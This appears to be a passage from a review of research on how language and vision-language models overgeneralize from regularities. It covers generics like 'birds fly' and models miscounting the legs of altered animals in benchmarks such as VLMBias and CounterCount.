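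People might instead have understood "all ducks" as all species of duck, or as all female ducks. To discourage these readings, the researchers told another group how many animals there were, for example 431 million ducks. Acceptance of statements like "all lions have manes" fell to 30%. These readings may explain part of the effect, although the numbers could also have made people more careful.

People still accepted statements such as "all ducks lay eggs" moments after denying that male ducks lay eggs, so ignorance does not explain the error either. This also shows that the error is milder than most overgeneralization in this field. Someone who accepts the statement may know that drakes do not lay eggs, unlike people in laboratory tasks who put an exception in the wrong category after repeated correction. The experiments on these statements recorded yes or no answers but not confidence.

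### Testing language models for the same effect

In *Generic Overgeneralization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Ralethe and Buys (2022) looked for the effect in BERT and RoBERTa, two early models that predict hidden words. They put a hidden word before generics such as "lions have manes" and checked how highly the models ranked "all", "every", "most", "some", "few" and "many". BERT's top five words for this sentence were "all", "most", "some", "every" and "many". RoBERTa ranked "some" first.

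The researchers counted a high rank for any of the six words as a sign of overgeneralization. This is a weak test because "some lions have manes" is true, and words like these are common before plural nouns whether or not the sentence is true.

They then trained the models further on about 400,000 facts about animals. Quantity words ranked lower afterward, which they took as a sign that the effect had weakened. But BERT's top prediction was now "mountain", and mountain lions have no manes. In "... lions are animals", where "all" would be correct, both models now ranked "all" fourth or fifth. The extra training may have made the models more likely to predict animal names at the start of a sentence, rather than better at handling exceptions.

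In another test, Ralethe and Buys trained the models to distinguish generics from other sentences, then gave them false versions such as "most lions have manes" and "few tigers have stripes". The models labelled only 6 to 10% of these as non-generic, and 12 to 19% after the training on facts. Because the task was to recognize a type of sentence rather than judge its truth, these errors do not show that the models treated the statements as true. A model that labels "few tigers have stripes" as a generic is ignoring "few" rather than overestimating how many tigers have stripes.

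Allaway, Bhagavatula, Leslie and colleagues later tested more capable models. In *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (2024), they prompted large language models and found that these models also extended generics to universal claims and had trouble with exceptions.

Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, used output probabilities instead of written answers. They put "all", "most" or "some" before generics from web pages and Reddit, and recorded which word made the rest of the sentence most predictable. For "tigers have stripes", this means comparing the probability of "stripes" after "all tigers have", "most tigers have" and "some tigers have". In three Mistral models, that word was "all" for about 40% of the generics, "most" for about 40% and "some" for about 18%.

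The researchers suggest that the large share for "all" reflects overgeneralization. It could also reflect generics that have no exceptions, such as "beetles are insects", and the researchers say separating the two explanations would require more detailed labels.

### Giving up "birds fly" because of penguins

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) found the opposite error in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*. They tested whether seven open models from 2023, including Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, would continue to accept a generic when given new information. Each prompt showed a conversation in which the model had already agreed that birds fly. The user then mentioned that penguins don't fly and asked again whether "birds fly" was true. In other versions, the user mentioned a supporting example, such as owls, or something irrelevant, such as a use for garden hoes.

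Some of the generics were everyday statements from Allaway and colleagues' *Penguins Don't Fly*, which supplied about 19,000 examples and exceptions for about 650 generics. The rest were abstract, such as "birds have property P".

When given an exception, every model agreed with the generics significantly less often, and agreement with the abstract ones fell to zero in four of the seven models. By Leidinger and colleagues' own account, this is the reverse of human default reasoning, though they describe it as similar. People still accept "birds fly" when someone mentions penguins, whereas a strictly deductive reasoner would stop accepting it.

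The abstract generics are weaker evidence of an error. If a model's only information about property P is that birds supposedly have it and eagles do not, doubting the general claim is reasonable. The everyday generics are a fairer test because the models had accepted them before the exception came up.

Results from the other two versions of the prompt suggest that logic was not the main problem. Agreement also fell significantly after supporting examples, in one model to below 10% on the abstract generics. After irrelevant statements, such as ones about hoes when the generic was about birds, four models agreed with fewer than half of the everyday generics they had just accepted. Repeating the question may have acted as a hint that the first answer was wrong. Only OpenHermes, a version of Mistral-7B, stayed above 85% agreement on both sets after irrelevant statements. The researchers took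 the majority answer over three wordings and did not measure confidence.

### Twenty patterns of default reasoning

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 for both errors, using 20 patterns of inference from the literature on non-monotonic logic. One is the Polly inference, with a bird called Tweety. In another, the *Penguin Principle*, the premises are that birds fly, penguins don't, all penguins are birds and Tweety is a penguin, and the default conclusion is that Tweety doesn't fly. A third tests whether an exception affects an unrelated property. If dogs are hairy and have four legs, and Fido is a three-legged dog, Fido is still presumably hairy.

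The models answered yes or no, so guessing would score 50% on average. For the 15 patterns on which experts agree, Claude 3 Opus (96.5%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (96.0%) scored highest. Code Llama 34B scored lowest, at 6.5%, which is so far below 50% that it must have had a systematic bias. Scores were similar when the questions used invented kinds, such as "zarpies", so the models were not just recalling facts about birds.

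Kirkpatrick and Sterken also report averages over all 28 models for some patterns, and these separate the two errors.

| Premises and question | Right answer | Average correct |
|---|---|---|
| Birds fly and Tweety is a bird. Does Tweety fly? | Yes | 81% |
| The same, but Tweety doesn't fly. Does Tweety fly? | No | 87% |
| Heavy blocks are on the table. A and B are heavy, but A is not on the table. Is B? | Yes | 59% |
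| The same, but A is only a possible exception. Is B on the table? | Yes | 62% |

The models were good at withdrawing a conclusion about the exception but much worse at applying the regularity to another member of the category. A tendency to answer "no" whenever the prompt mentions an exception would produce both results, since "no" is right for Tweety and wrong for block B. Most of the top models did well on the block problems, but Gemini 1.5 Pro did significantly worse than guessing on the first version.

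In the second and third rows, where overgeneralization looks like the lesser problem, the premises stated the exception outright. In the studies of surnames and rare facts, models had to recall the exception from memory, which is much harder. The scores also measure agreement with experts, but ordinary people often resist default conclusions about an individual, such as Fido, that is already exceptional in some other way.

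Asking the models to reason step by step before answering often lowered their accuracy. Among the 18 models that had scored above 75%, accuracy fell by an average of 11 points. The changes ranged from a loss of 42 points for Llama 2 Chat 70B to a gain of 17 for one version of GPT-4o. Two Llama 2 models and Yi Chat 34B account for more than half of the net loss, and the other 15 models lost an average of 5.6 points.

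Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the wrong answers of three models and found four kinds of mistake:

- treating a generic as a universal claim, so that any exception refuted it
- demanding deductive proof when the question asked only for a reasonable conclusion
- rejecting a generic because the property might not be common enough
- reasoning sensibly at each step and then giving an answer that contradicted the steps

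The first three can all lead a model to drop a sound regularity. The study did not include models trained to reason at length before answering, so the leading models of 2026 may not show the same losses.

The models also had to judge whether "Chuck is cute" follows deductively from "Chuck is a cat" and either "cats are cute" or "all cats are cute". It follows only with "all cats are cute", because "cats are cute" allows exceptions and Chuck could be one. On average, the models answered "yes" about 75% of the time in both cases. This could mean that they treat generics as universal claims, but models that tend to answer "yes" to short arguments, or that ignore the word "deductively", would give the same result.

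### "All bears", "bears" and "some bears"

More sensitive measurements show that some models do distinguish generics from universal claims. In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) adapted an experiment in which four-year-olds and adults learned that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" had an unfamiliar property. People were most willing to extend the property to a new bear after "all bears", less willing after "bears" and least willing after "some bears".

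The researchers first tested whether ten vision-language models, which accept both text and pictures, could recognize objects and understand "all" and "some". Many failed easy questions, for example answering "no" when asked whether all the blocks were red after reading that 20 out of 20 were. Only two of the models passed, the versions of Qwen3-VL with 4 and 8 billion weights.

These two models then received premises such as "bears are daxable", together with a picture of a bear or a mention of "my bear", and had to answer whether that bear was daxable. Confidence was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". In both models, confidence followed the same order as in humans, with and without pictures.

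This result is compatible with the 75% figures for Chuck the cat. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 95% after "all bears" and 85% after "bears", it answers "yes" both times, and a test that records only answers will not show the difference. However, the evidence comes from two small models of one family, and the properties were invented, so there was no known exception for the models to get wrong.

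The models' internal states also reflected meaning to some extent. Halfway through the larger model, the states for sentences with "every bear" resembled those for sentences with "all bears", and the states for sentences with "certain bears" resembled those for sentences with "some bears". The researchers did not test whether these similarities affected the models' answers.

### What makes a model accept a generic

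Abassy and colleagues asked why models accept some generics and not others. Twelve models, including two reasoning models from 2026, rated 84 generics that people had also rated and 732 natural ones. They also rated each generic's prevalence, cue validity and other qualities.

The models' judgements depended on more than whether most members of a category had a property. Like people, the models gave prevalence less weight when cue validity was high, although this pattern was often too weak to detect in a single model. They favoured characteristic properties, and most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed". They identified carrying malaria as a striking property, but this did not make them more likely to accept a generic about it. Some theories predict that striking properties do have this effect on people, though the evidence is mixed.

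The best predictor of whether a model accepted a generic was whether it rated the statement as factually accurate. This is not very surprising, because the two questions are so similar, but the models still rejected up to a quarter of the statements they considered accurate. The researchers also altered the internal states of six models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Giving a statement the internal "accuracy" of a higher-rated one raised its acceptability in five of the six models, by up to 1.8 points on the seven-point scale. Similar changes to the internal representation of how striking a property was had almost no effect.

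These smaller models' explanations for rejecting a generic tended to be that it was inaccurate or covered too many members of the kind. That is a good objection to "all birds fly" but not to "birds fly". This may be one reason similar models stopped accepting generics so easily when Leidinger and colleagues mentioned an exception, though nobody has tested this.

### Unlikely or impossible

A penguin is an unusual but possible bird. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models distinguish unusual events from impossible ones. They compared the probabilities that base models gave to sentences differing in one word. For example, an explorer is unlikely to give a car a parking ticket, but a brake cannot give one.

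The regularity here is that words in a sentence usually relate to its topic. "Brake" is an exception because it relates to cars, but a brake cannot issue tickets. When the possible word described a typical event, such as a doctor discovering a cure, the models usually gave it a higher probability than the impossible word. When the possible word was unusual and unrelated to the topic, and the impossible word was related, no model did better than guessing, and on average they did worse than guessing. The pattern was the same in English and Mandarin.

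The models overgeneralized by favouring a related word in sentences where it made no sense. Larger models did this too. In the Pythia family (14 million to 12 billion weights), performance on the other comparisons generally improved during training, but it never rose above chance on this one. These models are small by current standards, so the largest current models may behave differently.

The experiment measured only which sentence was more probable, so it does not show whether the models were confident. Word frequency also affected the results. Predicting a word is also different from judging whether an event is possible. For example, people reading about a long queue at an art museum expect "painting" more than "toothbrush" after "waiting in a long", although neither word makes sense there. A model could likewise give "brake" a higher probability than "explorer" and still answer correctly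 when asked whether a brake can write a parking ticket.

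## Vision-language models counting the legs of altered animals

Vision-language models give exceptions too little weight when they count the parts of familiar things. When shown a dog with five legs, they usually answer "four", the normal number for a dog, even though the exception is visible in the picture and they do not need to recall it from training. A language model that gives up "birds fly" because of penguins makes the opposite error by giving an exception too much weight.

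### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLMBias, a benchmark of altered pictures of well-known subjects. For the animal pictures, one AI model listed 100 species, and another drew each from the side and then added a leg. The researchers checked the results by hand and kept 91 animals, of which 23 were birds with three legs and 68 were mammals with five. Other pictures show an Adidas shoe with four stripes, a flag with a star missing or a chessboard with an extra row. The full set has 464 pictures, each in three sizes.

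The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Earlier benchmarks often asked misleading questions, so a wrong answer could have come from the wording rather than the picture.

Vo and colleagues tested five leading models of early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures. On the main set of altered pictures, they were right 17.05% of the time on average and gave the usual answer 75.7% of the time.

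| Subject | Right answers | Usual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Legs of animals | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Parts of logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% | 43.5% |

The illusions raise the average because their questions have yes-or-no answers and half of the pictures are the original illusions. One original shows two equal circles that look different in size, and its altered version shows circles that really are different sizes. The models got 78% of the originals right but 24% of the altered versions. Without the illusions, average accuracy on the benchmark is 11.4%.

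The game boards are also hard to interpret. A Go board has 19 lines each way, so counting 20 is difficult even for someone who doesn't expect 19, and a model can get a normal board right without counting. The animals are better evidence because counting to five is easy. In one test, 78 people saw the animals for between a fifth of a second and two seconds. Those given two seconds got 94% of the altered animals right. Those given a fifth of a second got 50% right and gave the usual number 34% of the time, so people also make this error when they have little time to look.

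Changing the question did not help the models much. When the researchers asked "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" and similar questions about the other subjects, the models answered correctly for only 25% of the altered pictures, which is worse than guessing. When the models were shown a normal animal beside its altered version, they detected the difference in the number of legs in only 12% of pairs. The altered pictures were new, but the models' training data may have included other animals with extra legs.

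### A regularity inside the picture

The patterned grids test models on a regularity that the researchers invented, so no model could have learned it from the web. Each cell contains circles or tally marks, and their number rises from one at the edge of the grid to a maximum in the middle. One cell breaks the pattern, for example because a circle is missing, and the model has to count the circles or tally marks in that cell.

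The five models were right 22.4% of the time, and 56% of their wrong answers were the number that fit the pattern. A model can apparently pick up a regularity from a single picture and apply it to an exception in the same picture. But Vo and colleagues did not test the models on grids without an exception, so some of these errors may have another cause. For example, a model that looked at the wrong cell would often give the number that fit the pattern, since nearby cells at the same distance from the edge follow it.

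### Removing backgrounds, reasoning and tools

Vo and colleagues next removed the background from each picture or, for some of the drawn patterns, changed it substantially. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of usual answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. Only about half of the lost usual answers became right ones, and the share of other wrong answers rose from 7% to 27%. The background therefore encourages the usual answer, but it is not the only cause of errors. In the Waterbirds experiments, by contrast, networks recognized nearly all the birds once the background was plain grey.

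Longer reasoning had a similar effect. On the questions where the researchers could compare reasoning lengths, accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning grew longer, then declined. The share of usual answers kept falling, so beyond that point the models increasingly gave other wrong numbers. Models may reason longest about the pictures they find hardest, so this does not prove that long reasoning causes errors. o3 answered 36% of the questions without reasoning first.

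Some models can use tools to crop a picture or zoom in. With access to these tools, o4-mini was right on 25.1% of the questions, compared with 23.2% without them. It used them on only 30% of the questions, where its accuracy was 52%. The 52% may overstate the benefit, because the model chose when to use the tools. They helped little with questions about animals, on which it was right only 8% of the time even when it used them.

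Training a model to locate each item before counting worked much better than telling it to do so. Moondream, which has only two billion weights and outputs a position for each item it counts, got 74% of the altered animals right. Molmo-72B, which can also point at items, got 49% right overall and 90% when it pointed. Telling the five ordinary models to locate each leg before counting raised their accuracy on animals by less than one percentage point, to 2.8%.

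### A larger test with smaller counts

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) presents 554 pairs of pictures that differ in only one feature, such as a giraffe with one head and the same giraffe with five. The pairs cover 379 subjects, from insects to cottages and currency symbols. Most of the counts are small, so that errors are less likely to come from an inability to count. CDH-Bench, another benchmark from 2026, has 300 pairs, but counting is only one of its three kinds of anomaly. Alzahrani and colleagues also consider some of its pictures ambiguous.

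Fourteen open models and two closed ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered questions with four options each. Their average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones. Human accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 97.5%, but these figures are based on majority votes of 25 people per picture, which hide individual mistakes. The participants had also passed a screening test in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew to expect altered pictures. The gap between a typical person and the models is therefore probably a little smaller than these figures imply, but it is still very large.

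The usual count made up 77% of the models' errors on altered pictures, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. It still made up about 74% of errors when the models had to supply the number themselves, so the choice of options does not explain the result.

Models gave the usual count for 73% of altered insects and similar creatures but only 9% of altered houses. One likely reason is that the regularity is weaker for houses, since many cottages have more than one chimney, while nearly every insect has six legs. Legs are also harder to count in any case, because they are thinner and more numerous than chimneys.

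Results on model size differ between the two benchmarks. In VLMBias, the larger versions of two open models gave the usual answer more often than the smaller versions (for example, 68% against 53% for Qwen2.5-VL). In CounterCount, larger models gave it less often in every family except Gemma 3. The CounterCount models are mostly newer, so the earlier result may no longer hold in general. But size alone did not solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal pictures (96.9%) but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right, below the open Gemma-4-31B (64.6%).

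### Why missing parts are easier to overlook

Models gave the usual count for 64 to 67% of pictures with parts removed, compared with 22 to 36% of those with parts added. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook and that models fill the gap from prior knowledge. A network can detect an extra tail in the picture, but it can notice a missing leg only by finding fewer than four.

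Experience with ordinary photographs would add to this effect, because parts of an animal are often hidden. Suppose that, before counting, a model gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that a dog has four legs rather than three. If 10% of photographs of four-legged dogs show only three legs, seeing three still leaves odds of 100 to 1 that the dog has four. Now suppose the odds against five legs are also 1,000 to 1, but only one in 10,000 photographs of four-legged dogs seems to show five. Seeing five legs then makes five the better answer by 10 to 1. The researchers made sure the altered region was fully visible, so people could tell that a leg was missing, but a model may still treat the leg as hidden. Nobody has tested this explanation.

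The wording may also matter when nothing is left to count. "How many red cheeks does this Pikachu have?" suggests that it has some.

An added part is not always easy to notice. In VLMBias, every altered animal had an extra leg, and models still gave the usual number 94% of the time. A fifth leg among four similar ones is probably much harder to notice than a second tail. Most of the models in CounterCount were also newer than those in VLMBias.

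### Five tests of the cause

Alzahrani and colleagues then tried to find out why models give the usual count. The table shows the average effects, in percentage points, for multiple-choice questions about altered pictures.

| Change | Models | Right answers | Usual counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the subject "animal" instead of, say, "parrot" | 16 | almost no change | almost no change |
| Blur everything except the parts to count | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
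| Warn that some images are altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Turn on reasoning | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Strengthen attention to the altered part | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

The first test suggests that the models get the usual count by recognizing the subject in the picture, not by reading its name. Vo and colleagues found that adding names to the questions lowered two models' accuracy by an average of 4.8 points. This is compatible with the first test, because most of the drop came from questions about chess pieces and accuracy on animals did not change. However, those models were already wrong about almost every altered animal, so adding the name could hardly have lowered their accuracy further.

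The effect of blurring supports the idea that recognizing the subject triggers the usual answer, since blurring makes the subject harder to identify but leaves the counted parts sharp. The effect may be small because the parts themselves, such as a bird's feathered wing, often reveal the subject.

The warning said that counts might be unrealistic and that the model should count only what it saw. The models' average accuracy reached just 53.8%, while people's accuracy barely changed.

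Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off in all their experiments except one, which is therefore the most relevant for judging current systems. It tested only four open models, with up to 31 billion weights, and ran each one once. Leading models usually reason before answering, so the 49.5% average may understate how well they perform in ordinary use.

For the last test, the researchers measured attention, the weights that determine how much a network draws on each patch of the picture when it answers. When the answer was correct, attention to the altered part was 35% higher in Qwen3-VL-8B and 20% higher in Gemma-3-4B. This is only a correlation. A large, conspicuous part could both attract more attention and be easier to count.

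The researchers therefore increased the attention to the altered region directly. In the 5 to 10% of attention units that already focused most on it, they multiplied the region's weight by α (2 or 3) and rescaled the weights to add up to one. If the region had 5% of the attention, an α of 3 would raise its share to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.95), or about 14%. In some versions, these units could not use the rest of the picture. They tried 12 settings on the same pictures and reported the best one for each model, so the 3.3-point gain is an optimistic estimate.

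### Is the evidence there but underused?

Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that models contain some of the visual evidence they need but underuse it. The attention experiment gives this some support, because it raised accuracy without changing the picture. But it also gave the model some new information, because a person had marked where the altered part was. The gain also closed less than a tenth of the 42-point accuracy gap between normal and altered pictures. Underused evidence could explain more of the gap, because the intervention was crude, but this experiment does not show that.

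Vo and colleagues tested more directly whether a model's internal states contained evidence of an extra leg. They trained simple classifiers to separate four-legged mammals from five-legged ones using the internal states of LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small model that passes a picture through a vision encoder and then a language model.

| Source of the answer | Mammals, 4 or 5 legs | Drawings, 4 or 5 rectangles |
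|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the vision encoder | 95% | 99% |
| Classifier on the language model's last layer | 89% | 100% |
| The model's own answer | 50% | 66% |

The model answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals, even though a simple classifier could identify them using the states in the model's last layer. Similarly, the Waterbirds networks contained enough information to identify the bird even when they gave the wrong answer.

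There are two reasons for caution. First, an editing step added the fifth leg to the animals, so the classifiers may have detected traces of the editing as well as the leg. Second, the model also did badly on the rectangles, where that objection does not apply and nothing suggests that there should be four. Some of its trouble with animals must therefore come from a general weakness at turning what it encodes into a number.

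The two studies also differ on where the process fails. Alzahrani and colleagues link wrong answers to too little attention to the altered part. In an example from Vo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five rings of an altered Audi logo and still answered "4", so more attention would not have corrected that answer.

Another experiment by Vo and colleagues suggests that some models cannot count the legs even when they stop giving the usual number. The researchers showed two models a labelled four-legged animal and a labelled five-legged one, then told them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. o4-mini gave the usual number 13% of the time, down from 97%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%. Nearly four-fifths of its answers were other wrong numbers. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%, perhaps because it already had the visual evidence but had not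 been using it. But three-quarters of the test animals had five legs, like the labelled example, so GPT-4.1 could have done well by repeating "five".

Prior knowledge clearly determines which wrong number the models give. Whether it also causes the errors seems to vary between models, and perception still looks like a serious limitation for some. In *Pixels versus Priors* (2025), however, models' predictions started from memorized knowledge but shifted towards the visual evidence in the middle and later layers, and ultimately matched the picture. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) uses classic illusions to test whether 15 models change their answers when the picture contradicts prior knowledge.

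### How confident are the errors?

A model that often gives the usual answer is not necessarily confident in it. If the model always outputs its most likely answer, it may output "four" when "four" is only slightly more likely than "five". The open models in CounterCount output their most likely answer in nearly all the experiments, and Alzahrani and colleagues did not measure confidence.

Vo and colleagues did so for two models, by asking each question five times and then asking the model to rate its confidence.

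| Model | Right answers | Agreement across five answers | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 19.5% | 90.8% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.2% | 94.8% | 97.8% |

These averages include correct answers, but too few to explain the high figures. Even if Claude had been 100% confident every time it was right, its average stated confidence when wrong would have been about 97%. The same calculation for o4-mini gives at least 81%. Stated ratings can be unreliable, but agreement between repeated answers was also high, so these two models' errors were confident by both measures.

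### Newer models

Progress on VLMBias has been uneven. In tests by Vo and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 30.7%, while Grok 4 scored 17.7%, lower than the older o4-mini. ByteDance has since tested newer models alongside its own Seed models. The first two scores below come from the *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) and the others from a later version of ByteDance's *Seed2.0* page.

| Model | VLMBias score |
|---|---|
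| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5 |
| Seed2.0 Lite, April 2026 version | 80.6 |

The best of these scores are more than four times the 2025 average, so general-purpose vision-language models can largely overcome this error. It is unclear from the scores whether the improvement came from better vision, more effective reasoning, or training on similar altered pictures. The benchmark has been public since 2025, so the training data may have included such pictures.

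An overall score can also hide which subjects improved. GPT-5 counted correctly for 85% of the altered sets of chess pieces but only 5% of the altered animals.
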